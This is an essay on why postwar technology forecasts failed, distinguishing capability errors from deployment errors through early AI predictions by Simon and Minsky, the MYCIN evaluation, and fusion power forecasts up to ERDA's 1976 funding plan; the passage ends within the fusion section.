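# Capability errors and deployment errors in postwar technology forecasts

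## Technology that would not work and technology that was not used

In 1965 the American economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine could. In the 1950s promoters of nuclear power forecast merchant fleets driven by reactors. The American ship Savannah showed in the 1960s that a reactor could drive a cargo ship, but the world has built only three more nuclear cargo ships.

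Organised technology forecasting is about as old as these two predictions. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces it to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what research should follow. RAND, a research organisation created a few years later to advise the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The Council defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This definition lists performance and rate of diffusion separately, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

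A forecast's *threshold* is the performance, reliability and cost at which the forecast use becomes possible, as set by the forecast's wording. A *capability error* is a forecast that failed because the technology did not reach the threshold by the forecast's date. A *deployment error* is a forecast that failed because people did not buy, permit or use the technology as forecast, although it had reached the threshold. The *deployment lag* is the time between reaching the threshold and reaching the forecast level of use. Some forecasts also have a *funding condition*, which is spending on which the forecaster explicitly or implicitly made the outcome depend.

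Suppose someone forecast in 1960 that by 1980, 10% of a country's households would own a machine that irons a shirt in five minutes without scorching it and costs less than a month's wages. If the best machine of 1980 still scorches one shirt in ten, the forecast is a capability error. If shops have sold a machine that meets that threshold since 1970 but only 2% of households own one in 1980, it is a deployment error.

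Forecasters also underestimate technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives railways, cars, computers and wireless telephones as examples of technologies whose spread surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. The National Research Council adds personal computers, mobile phones and the Internet, whose markets early forecasters misjudged because they did not foresee how falling prices and network effects (the gain in a network's value as more people join it) would work together. Those errors involve both capability and deployment, because falling prices carry a technology over its threshold sooner and network effects speed up its use afterwards.

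### Diffusion

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among its possible users after its first use. It usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. The commonest formula for the curve is the logistic:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year t, m is the year in which half of them have it, and k sets the speed of adoption. With k at 0.4 a year, adoption takes six years to rise from 1% to 10% and another five and a half to reach 50%. The deployment lag therefore depends on the level of adoption being forecast as well as on the technology. For example, a forecast that half of homes will have an ironing machine implies a longer lag than a forecast that a tenth will.

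Technologies spread at very different speeds. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research on American factories in which productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. By contrast, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80% of students at one elite college had taken up generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It attributes this to students already owning the devices and paying nothing. The two figures measure different things, since a student who has tried a chatbot counts as an adopter, whereas factories gained little from their first few electric motors. So a forecast of adoption speed depends at least as much on the level of use the forecaster has in mind as on the technology.

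### Two formulas

The first formula splits the chance that a forecast comes true by its date, T:

P(forecast use by T) = P(threshold reached by T) × P(use by T, given the threshold)

The chance that a forecast comes true is exactly the chance that the technology reaches its threshold multiplied by the chance that it is then used as forecast, because the threshold is by definition the point before which that use is impossible. Suppose a 1960 forecast says that a tenth of homes will have an ironing machine by 1980. A careful observer gives the machine a 20% chance of reaching its threshold by 1970 and a 30% chance of reaching it between 1970 and 1980, so the chance of a working machine by 1980 is 50%. The observer thinks the machine has a 60% chance of being in a tenth of homes by 1980 if it comes early, but only a 10% chance if it comes late. The chance that the whole forecast comes true is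 then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 15%, and dividing that by 50% gives a 30% chance of use given the threshold. Anyone who repeats "even odds of a working machine" as "even odds of one in a tenth of homes" has overstated the chance more than threefold.

The second formula deals in years:

date of use = date of capability + deployment lag

The total lateness of a forecast is then the sum of two errors. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 expected a machine to be ready in 1972 and to reach a tenth of homes eight years later, in 1980. Instead, it was ready in 1977 and took fifteen years to reach that many homes. The forecast came true in 1992, twelve years late, with five years of error about the technology and seven about its use. Either error alone would have made the forecast late, since the slower adoption would have delayed it to 1987 and the later machine to 1985. It still counts as a deployment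 error, because in 1980 the machine existed and too few people had bought it.

The two errors can also cancel. If the machine had arrived in 1977 and reached a tenth of homes in three years, the predicted date of 1980 would have been right, even though the forecast was five years off on both the arrival date and the time to adoption.

Official forecasters already give separate dates for technological and "social" realisation. In Japan's Delphi survey, NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), 5,352 people answered questions on 702 topics. The forecast for farm robots that replace people was technological realisation in 2026 and social realisation in 2029. This three-year gap is much shorter than a deployment lag because NISTEP counts a technology as socially realised once it is available as a product or service, however few people buy it. Respondents did expect law to matter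 more for social realisation. For flying cars and drones able to carry people in cities, 64% chose new legal rules as a measure needed for technological realisation, and 80% chose them for social realisation.

When a forecast event has not happened yet, its delay can only be given as a lower limit, which grows every year. If no machine in 2026 can iron a shirt to the 1960 standard, a technology forecast for 1972 is at least 54 years late. The lag between sale and widespread ownership is unknown, because nobody has had the chance to buy or reject such a machine. If a good machine went on sale in 1977 and ownership is still at 2%, the lag is at least 49 years against an expected eight. A record of old failures therefore probably leaves out some errors about demand, because some machines that never worked might not have sold even if they had worked.

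When a forecast's date has not yet passed, its errors cannot be counted, but one can estimate the chance that the technology will work and the chance that it will be used. These estimates need different evidence, and experts often seem to disagree when they are discussing different questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, which they take to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. A very low probability that the technology will work is also hard to justify. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper, concedes at the outset that proving a technology will not arrive requires ruling out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. It adds that optimists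 may likewise fail to imagine all the ways in which development can stall.

### The test for each case

Four questions apply to every historical forecast:

1. What did the forecaster say, when, and for what date?
2. What existed on that date?
3. Which condition failed first, the threshold or the use?
4. What has happened since?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues describe the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment, which its wording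 rules out. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have made the same mistake. As the question is worded, the 2047 forecast will be correct if machines can do every task better and more cheaply by then, even if nobody uses them.

The date of a forecast also matters. *Failed technology futures*, a historical survey of how people expected computers and telecommunications to affect traffic, argues that the shift from sweeping promises to more sober assessments is inherent in how technologies develop. A forecaster's later, milder version is therefore a separate forecast, and scoring it in place of the original would make the forecaster's record look better than it was.

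Whether a forecast technology counts as existing by a given date depends on the standard used. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) extracted 81 statements about weapons and equipment in 2020 from publications of the 1990s and asked ten senior army scientists and engineers to judge them. A statement counted as entirely true if somebody in any technologically developed country had built such a system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, had offered it for sale, or had put it into use, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out how widely armies had fielded a system, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. Another scoring project they describe instead dated each technology by the year it reached 30% adoption in industrialised countries, so a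 machine that worked but did not sell would meet the first standard but not the second.

On the third question, a forecast is classified by its earliest failure. If the machine did not work by the forecast date, the forecast is a capability error, even if there is good reason to think nobody would have bought the machine. Later history can show whether deployment would also have failed. If the technology reached its threshold twenty years late and spread at once, capability was the only problem, but if it then sat in warehouses, deployment was a problem too.

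### Where the threshold sits

The main objection is that the choice of threshold can erase the distinction between capability errors and deployment errors. The threshold includes cost, and if the required cost is "a price people will pay", then any technology that people did not buy was by definition too expensive. It never reached its threshold, so every deployment error becomes a capability error. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists commuting by helicopter among the futures that never came. One person will say that the technology worked, since helicopters fly, and that commuters did not want it. Another will say that a helicopter cheap, quiet and simple enough for commuters has never existed. Conversely, if a single flight by a prototype is enough to meet the threshold, almost no forecast fails on capability.

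A deeper version of the objection is that "working" may not be a technical fact at all. According to a Physics World review of Vaclav Smil's book on failed inventions, Smil remarks that historians may object to the term "failed technology" because success is often a result of social context. Cost is the plainest example. A factory that makes a thousand ironing machines a year has to charge more for each than one that makes a million, so weak demand can keep the price above the threshold and make a failure of use look like a failure of engineering.

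A scorer should set the threshold for whether a technology worked from the forecast's own words, before looking at the outcome. If the forecaster named a price, that price is the threshold. If the forecaster said only that a new machine would replace an old one, a fair reading is that it had to do the old one's job at roughly the old one's cost. Where the words support two readings, the scorer classifies the case under both and records whether the class changes. Concorde's class does change, because it carried paying passengers at supersonic speed but not at a fare near the ordinary one.

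Fixing the threshold in advance does not remove judgement. Many forecasts are vague, and Kott and Perconti list it as a limitation of their study that different experts may have filled the gaps with different assumptions. But scorers at least cannot move a fixed threshold to get the answer they prefer. The cases that switch class are also informative, because in them the technology worked, but at a price that few people would pay.

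### Forecasts that depended on money

Forecasts that depended on research that was never fully funded do not fit cleanly into either class. An engineer might say that a device will work in twenty years if the government spends a certain sum, and the government then spends a third of it, as happened to the American fusion plan of the 1970s. If the device does not work twenty years later, the forecast counts as a capability error by the definition, but its condition was never met, so the outcome hardly tests the engineer's judgement of the technology. It is not a deployment error either, because the government decided not to spend the full sum before there was a working device to deploy.

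The probability formula can take the condition in:

P(threshold by T) = P(funded) × P(threshold by T, if funded) + P(not funded) × P(threshold by T, if not funded)

If a project has a 30% chance of getting the money, a 60% chance of success with it and a 5% chance without it, its overall chance of success is 0.18 + 0.035, or 21.5%. An engineer who announces 60% as the chance of success with the money has made no technical mistake. The mistake is made by whoever reports the figure without the condition, and people who score forecasts can make it too. Kott and Perconti replaced qualified statements, such as "if research Z makes sufficient progress, X will be available by 2020", with the plain assertion that X would be available by 2020. This makes scoring possible, but it counts some forecasts as wrong when their conditions were not met. Grace and colleagues instead wrote the condition into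 the question. For the individual tasks in their survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not it would.

Lack of funding is a convenient excuse for a failed forecast, since almost any late technology could have had more money. It should count only if records show that the money did not come, and if the forecaster had either stated the required spending at the time or published a plan that plainly required it. If the money came and the device still did not work, the forecast was an ordinary capability error. A forecaster who promised a date unconditionally, knowing that nobody had yet agreed to pay, also made an incorrect forecast about budgets.

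## Machine intelligence: the forecasts of 1957 to 1970

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He spoke for himself and for Allen Newell, a RAND researcher with whom he had written some of the first programs that searched for solutions to problems instead of following a fixed calculation. The text, which Simon and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions. Within ten years, by November 1967:

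1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

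The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show what the two men based this on. One program could tell a handwritten O from an A, another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw found proofs in logic. Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

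Simon's forecasts became broader in 1960. In an essay about whether machines would manage the corporation, he wrote that in much less than twenty-five years people would have "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" (discussed in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He expected computers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace.

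American Heritage (2001) gives 1985 as the deadline for Simon's twenty-year forecast about "any work that a man can do", counting from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the forecast to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980 when counted from first publication. The 1965 book reused older material. *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* lists three subjects for it, and two of them have the titles of work Simon published in 1960.

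Marvin Minsky, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for this forecast was between 1992 and 1997.

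| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Met | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 29½ |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 on a middle reading, 1976 on a loose one | 29, or 9 |
| Critics value computer music | 1957 | 1967 | Disputed, perhaps the 1990s | About 30 |
| Most psychological theories are programs | 1957 | 1967 | Not met | At least 58 |
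| Computers duplicate the brain's problem-solving | 1960 | 1970 | Disputed, not before the 2020s | At least 50 |
| Machines able to perform every human function in organisations | 1960 | Before 1985 | Not met | At least 41 |
| Machines able to do any human work | 1960, again 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | Not met | At least 46, or 41 |
| Few areas of intellect outside the machine's realm | 1967 | 1992–1997 | Disputed, not before the 2020s | At least 23 |

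The table leaves out the most extravagant forecast of the period. In a Life magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and greatly exaggerates a Stanford robot's abilities.

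Some forecasters gave ranges and revised them. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the expected date for machines that would design better machines, and by 1970 he had moved that date back sixteen years, to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

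### When the predictions came true

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov kept his title, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that barred computers, so it is fair to say their prediction came true with this match. Some chess players had doubted the prediction early on. One of them recalls, on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, that he read the articles on the Newell, Simon and Shaw chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". According to Langlois, Simon claimed in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off only by a factor of four. The prediction was for ten years from 1957, so a factor of four gives 1997, the year Deep Blue won.

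His claim about the other predictions was generous, and the prediction about a theorem is the hardest to judge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, too many to check by hand. The result is important, and it is secure because Georges Gonthier completed a check of the whole argument in 2005 with Coq, a program that verifies every logical step. But the conjecture dated from 1852, and Appel and Haken, not the computer, devised the proof strategy.

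Clement Lam's 1989 result has the same weakness. He showed that there is no projective plane of order 10, an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every two points share exactly one line and every two lines share exactly one point. As *Computers in mathematical proofs* (1989) reported, the search took 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer, far too much for anyone to check by hand. In 2021 Curtis Bright and colleagues repeated the search in a form that produced certificates others could check. They confirmed the result but found inconsistencies in the earlier searches.

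A better candidate came in October 1996, when EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, answered a question Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Robbins had asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. EQP searched for about eight days and found a proof that they were. The proof was short enough for mathematicians to follow, and other programs confirmed it. The program found the proof itself, but a person had proposed the statement, and few mathematicians would call the result central.

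If "discover" means that the machine must also find what to prove, the date is later still. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote and improved programs. One of these programs produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which was larger than any found before and can be verified directly by computer. If all these results are too minor to be "important", the remaining candidates are the proofs that AI systems have produced since 2025. Those that come with a formal proof in Lean, a verifier similar to Coq, are as secure as the four-colour theorem, provided the formal statement matches the original question. The others depend on checking by mathematicians.

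Whether the music prediction came true depends on who counts as a critic. Simon had already reported in 1957 that "a competent judge" found the ILLIAC computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. The usual candidate for fulfilling the prediction is the work of David Cope, whose programs imitated classical composers. At a concert in 1997, many listeners took a piece by one of his programs for genuine Bach, but that is better evidence of skill at imitation than of what critics valued.

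The prediction about psychology is the only one of the four that is explicitly about adoption. Theories in the form of programs already existed in 1957, when Newell and Simon were using their logic program to predict how people solved problems. If the existence of such theories meets the capability threshold, the prediction was a deployment error, because psychologists went on writing most of their theories in other ways. It was a capability error if the threshold is a programming method that could express most of psychology, including emotion, personality and child development. The second reading seems fairer, because the programs of 1967 covered little beyond puzzles, games and simple learning tasks.

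### Why the early programs did not scale

The other forecasts in the table were about what machines could do, and the machines could not do it by the deadlines. The early programs worked on small problems, and their designers assumed that the same methods, scaled up, would work on large ones. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), after his first programs Newell focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities that stopped them from growing into a general theory of the mind.

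The main obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with b choices at each step has b^d sequences to examine if it looks d steps ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 35^6, or 1.8 billion, sequences. A machine that examined a thousand positions a second would take three weeks to do this, while Deep Blue, at some 200 million a second, would take nine seconds. Looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by 1,225.

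Small problems hide the limits of exhaustive search. In an interview recorded by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, an AI researcher described a puzzle in which people struggle for an hour to fit pieces into a rectangle. A colleague's program tried every possibility and listed all the solutions in a couple of minutes. The researcher did not think the computer was very smart, and said the method works if the problem is small enough and there is a way to tell when it is solved.

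Simon and Newell knew that exhaustive search was hopeless for large problems, so they used *heuristics*, rules of thumb that let a program ignore most possibilities. A good heuristic could cut the search enormously, but programmers had to find new ones for each subject because a rule that worked in logic was no help in chess.

Programs also lacked everyday knowledge. In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a child's toy box and the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that "pen" means a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens, and no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, and that getting there might take "some time and significant innovation". Langlois gives the example of making a midnight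 snack. This is trivial for a person, who ignores nearly everything that is logically possible but irrelevant, and very hard for a machine that has to be told what to ignore.

Forecasters also underestimated how much computing would be needed. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. The 704 carried out about 40,000 instructions a second.

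The roboticist Hans Moravec later estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain, most fully in "When will computer hardware match the human brain?" (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its function is relatively well understood. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second (10 × 1,000,000 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

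AI laboratories in the 1960s worked on machines that managed at most about a million instructions a second. By Moravec's estimate, these machines were 100 million times too slow to match the human brain, and the IBM 704 was 2.5 billion times too slow. Closing the smaller gap takes about 27 doublings of computing power, or 40 years if power doubles every eighteen months and 53 if it doubles every two years. The hardware a forecaster needed in 1967 would therefore have arrived between about 2007 and 2020.

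The estimate is rough because it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that a program could do the brain's work in the same number of steps. Powerful hardware is also not sufficient by itself. The supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Still, the shortfall in computing power shows that Simon's and Minsky's deadlines were out of reach for any method that needed computing on the brain's scale, however good the programming.

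### The sceptics, ALPAC and Lighthill

The table above gives a distorted picture of what experts believed. Most early papers in the field contain no dates at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish forecasts. In the earliest survey he found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. In 1965, RAND published a long critique of the field's methods by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, though he admits he cannot know what he would have thought of it without hindsight.

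John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was another sceptic. In 1961, when Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 would one day read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Soon afterwards Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had asked to assess their spending on machine translation. The committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. It found that computer translation with human correction was slower and less accurate than human translation, and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators and doubted that machine translation was urgently needed.

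Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review of the field from the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who reported in 1973. He divided the field into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and work bridging the two, which consisted largely of building robots. He saw value in the first two, though their results had disappointed, but little in the third. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, and noted that programs did well only when people had built a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem into them. After much effort, chess programs played at the level of good club amateurs.

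The textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes attributes large cuts to both reports. The American government cancelled its funding for machine translation, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. These cuts can hardly explain the failure of the four 1957 predictions, which fell due in 1967, barely a year after ALPAC reported. They could have affected the later predictions more, but Muehlhauser also cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who regarded 1975 to 1985 as boom years in which government and industry funding held up overall. The forecasters had not made their dates depend on a particular budget, though Good did attach a cost to his 1978 date of about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. Muehlhauser's sources mostly agree that by the mid-1970s, and perhaps earlier, researchers had recognised that the problem was harder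 than they had thought. Minsky said in 1982 that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### Simon on who would do the work

Simon's forecasts of 1960 were explicitly about capability. A prediction that machines will be able to think and decide, he wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". Their use would depend on economics, specifically on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker or machine should do the tasks at which it is relatively most productive, even if it is better at everything.

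Simon's example was a computer that does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper and takes dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer. An hour of computer time saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. As long as computer time is scarce, a firm does better to use it for bookkeeping and hire people to take dictation. Simon therefore expected the share of bookkeepers to fall and the share of stenographers to rise, although the machine was much faster at both jobs.

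RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had already argued that once programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility than on the economic and other consequences. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, citing Simon's 1965 book, gives the principle as the standard reply to the fear that machines will replace people, since both can be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. But the principle does not guarantee good wages. If computers become so cheap that an hour of computer time costs less than 100 hours of a stenographer's pay, the firm will buy more computers and use them for dictation too, unless people accept lower pay.

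Simon's sentence about machines doing "any work that a man can do" is much less radical in context. He followed it with a list of jobs that people would keep, such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground, some manual work, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face. He expected people to spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

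Langlois finds that these predictions about work hold up remarkably well, "perhaps unlike" Simon's better-known ones about AI. He credits the economic reasoning that it is usually cheaper to simplify a task until a specialised machine can do it than to build a machine as flexible as a person. A simpler explanation is that many people kept flexible jobs because no machine could do them at any price. Simon was forecasting how people and machines would divide the work once machines could do all of it, and in 1985 they could not. His forecast of occupations came out roughly right, but his theory of how firms would use fully capable machines remained untested.

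### MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, did well on its main test, but hardly anyone used it. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built it to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. The team worked with specialists to write several hundred rules of the form "if these findings hold, then this organism is likely". A doctor entered information in response to prompts, and the program combined the rules that applied and recommended a drug and dose. The team did not have to solve the general problem of intelligence, because the program needed knowledge of only one narrow subject.

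Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each from a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that a computer had written some of them. Each source therefore received 80 judgements.

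The judges found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 65% of their judgements. The Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treatments actually given 57.5% and the student 30%. MYCIN also never failed to cover an organism that needed treatment. But its lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80, far too few to show that it was better, and the sample was only ten cases of one disease. The evaluation does support the conclusion that MYCIN's advice on meningitis was about as good as a specialist's.

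No hospital adopted the program for routine care. A consultation could take half an hour or more, because the doctor had to type in answers that were already in the patient's notes. The program ran on a large research computer that the hospital's wards and laboratories did not share. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor had to suspect one of these before consulting it. It was also unclear who would be responsible if a patient was harmed after a doctor followed its advice.

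Whether MYCIN was a deployment failure depends on whether the threshold is good advice or a tool that a busy doctor can consult in a few minutes. By 1979 MYCIN's advice was good enough and doctors did not take it up, but the technology of the time could not make it that quick to consult. The fairest reading is probably in between, because the obstacles were the cost of computers and the lack of electronic records, which better medical reasoning would not have removed.

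Programs built the same way did find users where those obstacles were absent. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. R1's users worked for the company that owned it, the orders followed a standard form, and a mistake cost money instead of endangering a patient.

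## Controlled fusion power

No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to anyone, so every forecast of fusion power that has come due has failed before customers could accept or reject the product. MYCIN, by contrast, gave good advice that doctors did not use. People disagree about whether the fusion forecasts failed because physicists misjudged the problem or because governments declined to pay for solving it.

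Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei collide hard enough to fuse at about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The most studied type of machine, the *tokamak*, uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber. The other main approach uses lasers to crush a fuel pellet so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

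The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to repay the energy spent on heating it. Physicists combine these two requirements in one product:

n × τ ≥ about 10^20

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre, and τ is the *confinement time*, the number of seconds the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. A tokamak plasma is about a hundred-thousandth as dense as air, so it has to hold its heat for about a second. A laser-driven pellet burns for less than a billionth of a second, so it has to be billions of times denser than the tokamak plasma.

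A fusion machine can succeed by three standards. *Fuel gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that reaches the fuel. *Plant gain* is the electricity the whole plant could produce divided by the electricity it uses. The third standard is producing electricity at a price somebody will pay. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, shows the gap between the first two in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). In 2023 the European tokamak JET produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, a fuel gain of 0.33. That fusion power could have generated about 7 megawatts of electricity, but the machine drew about 500 megawatts from the grid, so its plant gain was about one seventieth.

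### From Bhabha to the act of 1980

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. He predicted there that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades (IAEA 2008). Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fusion was a long-range project and that uranium would be the standard fuel for some time.

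A speaker for the IAEA later argued that Bhabha's forecast came true "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined a plasma at about 12 million degrees and produced neutrons, which fusion gives off. But Bhabha had also said that the discovery would solve the world's energy problem for ever, and those tokamaks used far more energy than they released. In 1958, Time's *Monster Conference* reported that he stood by his forecast of twenty years from 1955 for generating fusion electricity. By that standard, the forecast is at least 51 years late.

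In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a machine at the Harwell laboratory that squeezed plasma with an electric current, was giving off neutrons. Their statement was cautious about where the neutrons came from, but when reporters pressed Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. The Daily Sketch's headline the next morning was "A Sun of our own!", according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. By May the scientists had withdrawn the claim. The neutrons had come from a few nuclei that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated to high speed. The rest of the plasma was much too cool to produce them, and more power would not have turned ZETA into a reactor.

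In September 1958 Cockcroft told the second Geneva conference that break-even, where fusion yields as much energy as goes in, might well take ten years. He thought it would take at least another ten to find out whether an economic power station was practical. He credited this timescale to his colleague Peter Thonemann and said that the American physicist Edward Teller's was longer. Ten years later no machine was near break-even.

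By 1968 the outlook had improved. David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, implying a date between 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints his words. Richard Post, who worked on fusion at the Lawrence laboratory in California, was more optimistic. In *Fusion* (1971), he expected the first applications in the 1980s if budgets grew.

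The most detailed forecast of the period was *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran American fusion research. The plan gave a date for a demonstration reactor at each of several funding levels, which the planners called "Logics". The costs cover 1978 to the year the reactor starts, in 1978 dollars.

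| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Level IV costs less than level II because the laboratories would run for twelve fewer years. The cost rises again at level V, where the programme would build several large machines at once to save time. ERDA worked out level III in the most detail and varied the technical results as well as the funding. Under the same aggressive policy, good results brought the date forward to 1995 and poor ones delayed it to 2005. The planners warned that faster schedules could carry more risk, which they could not quantify.

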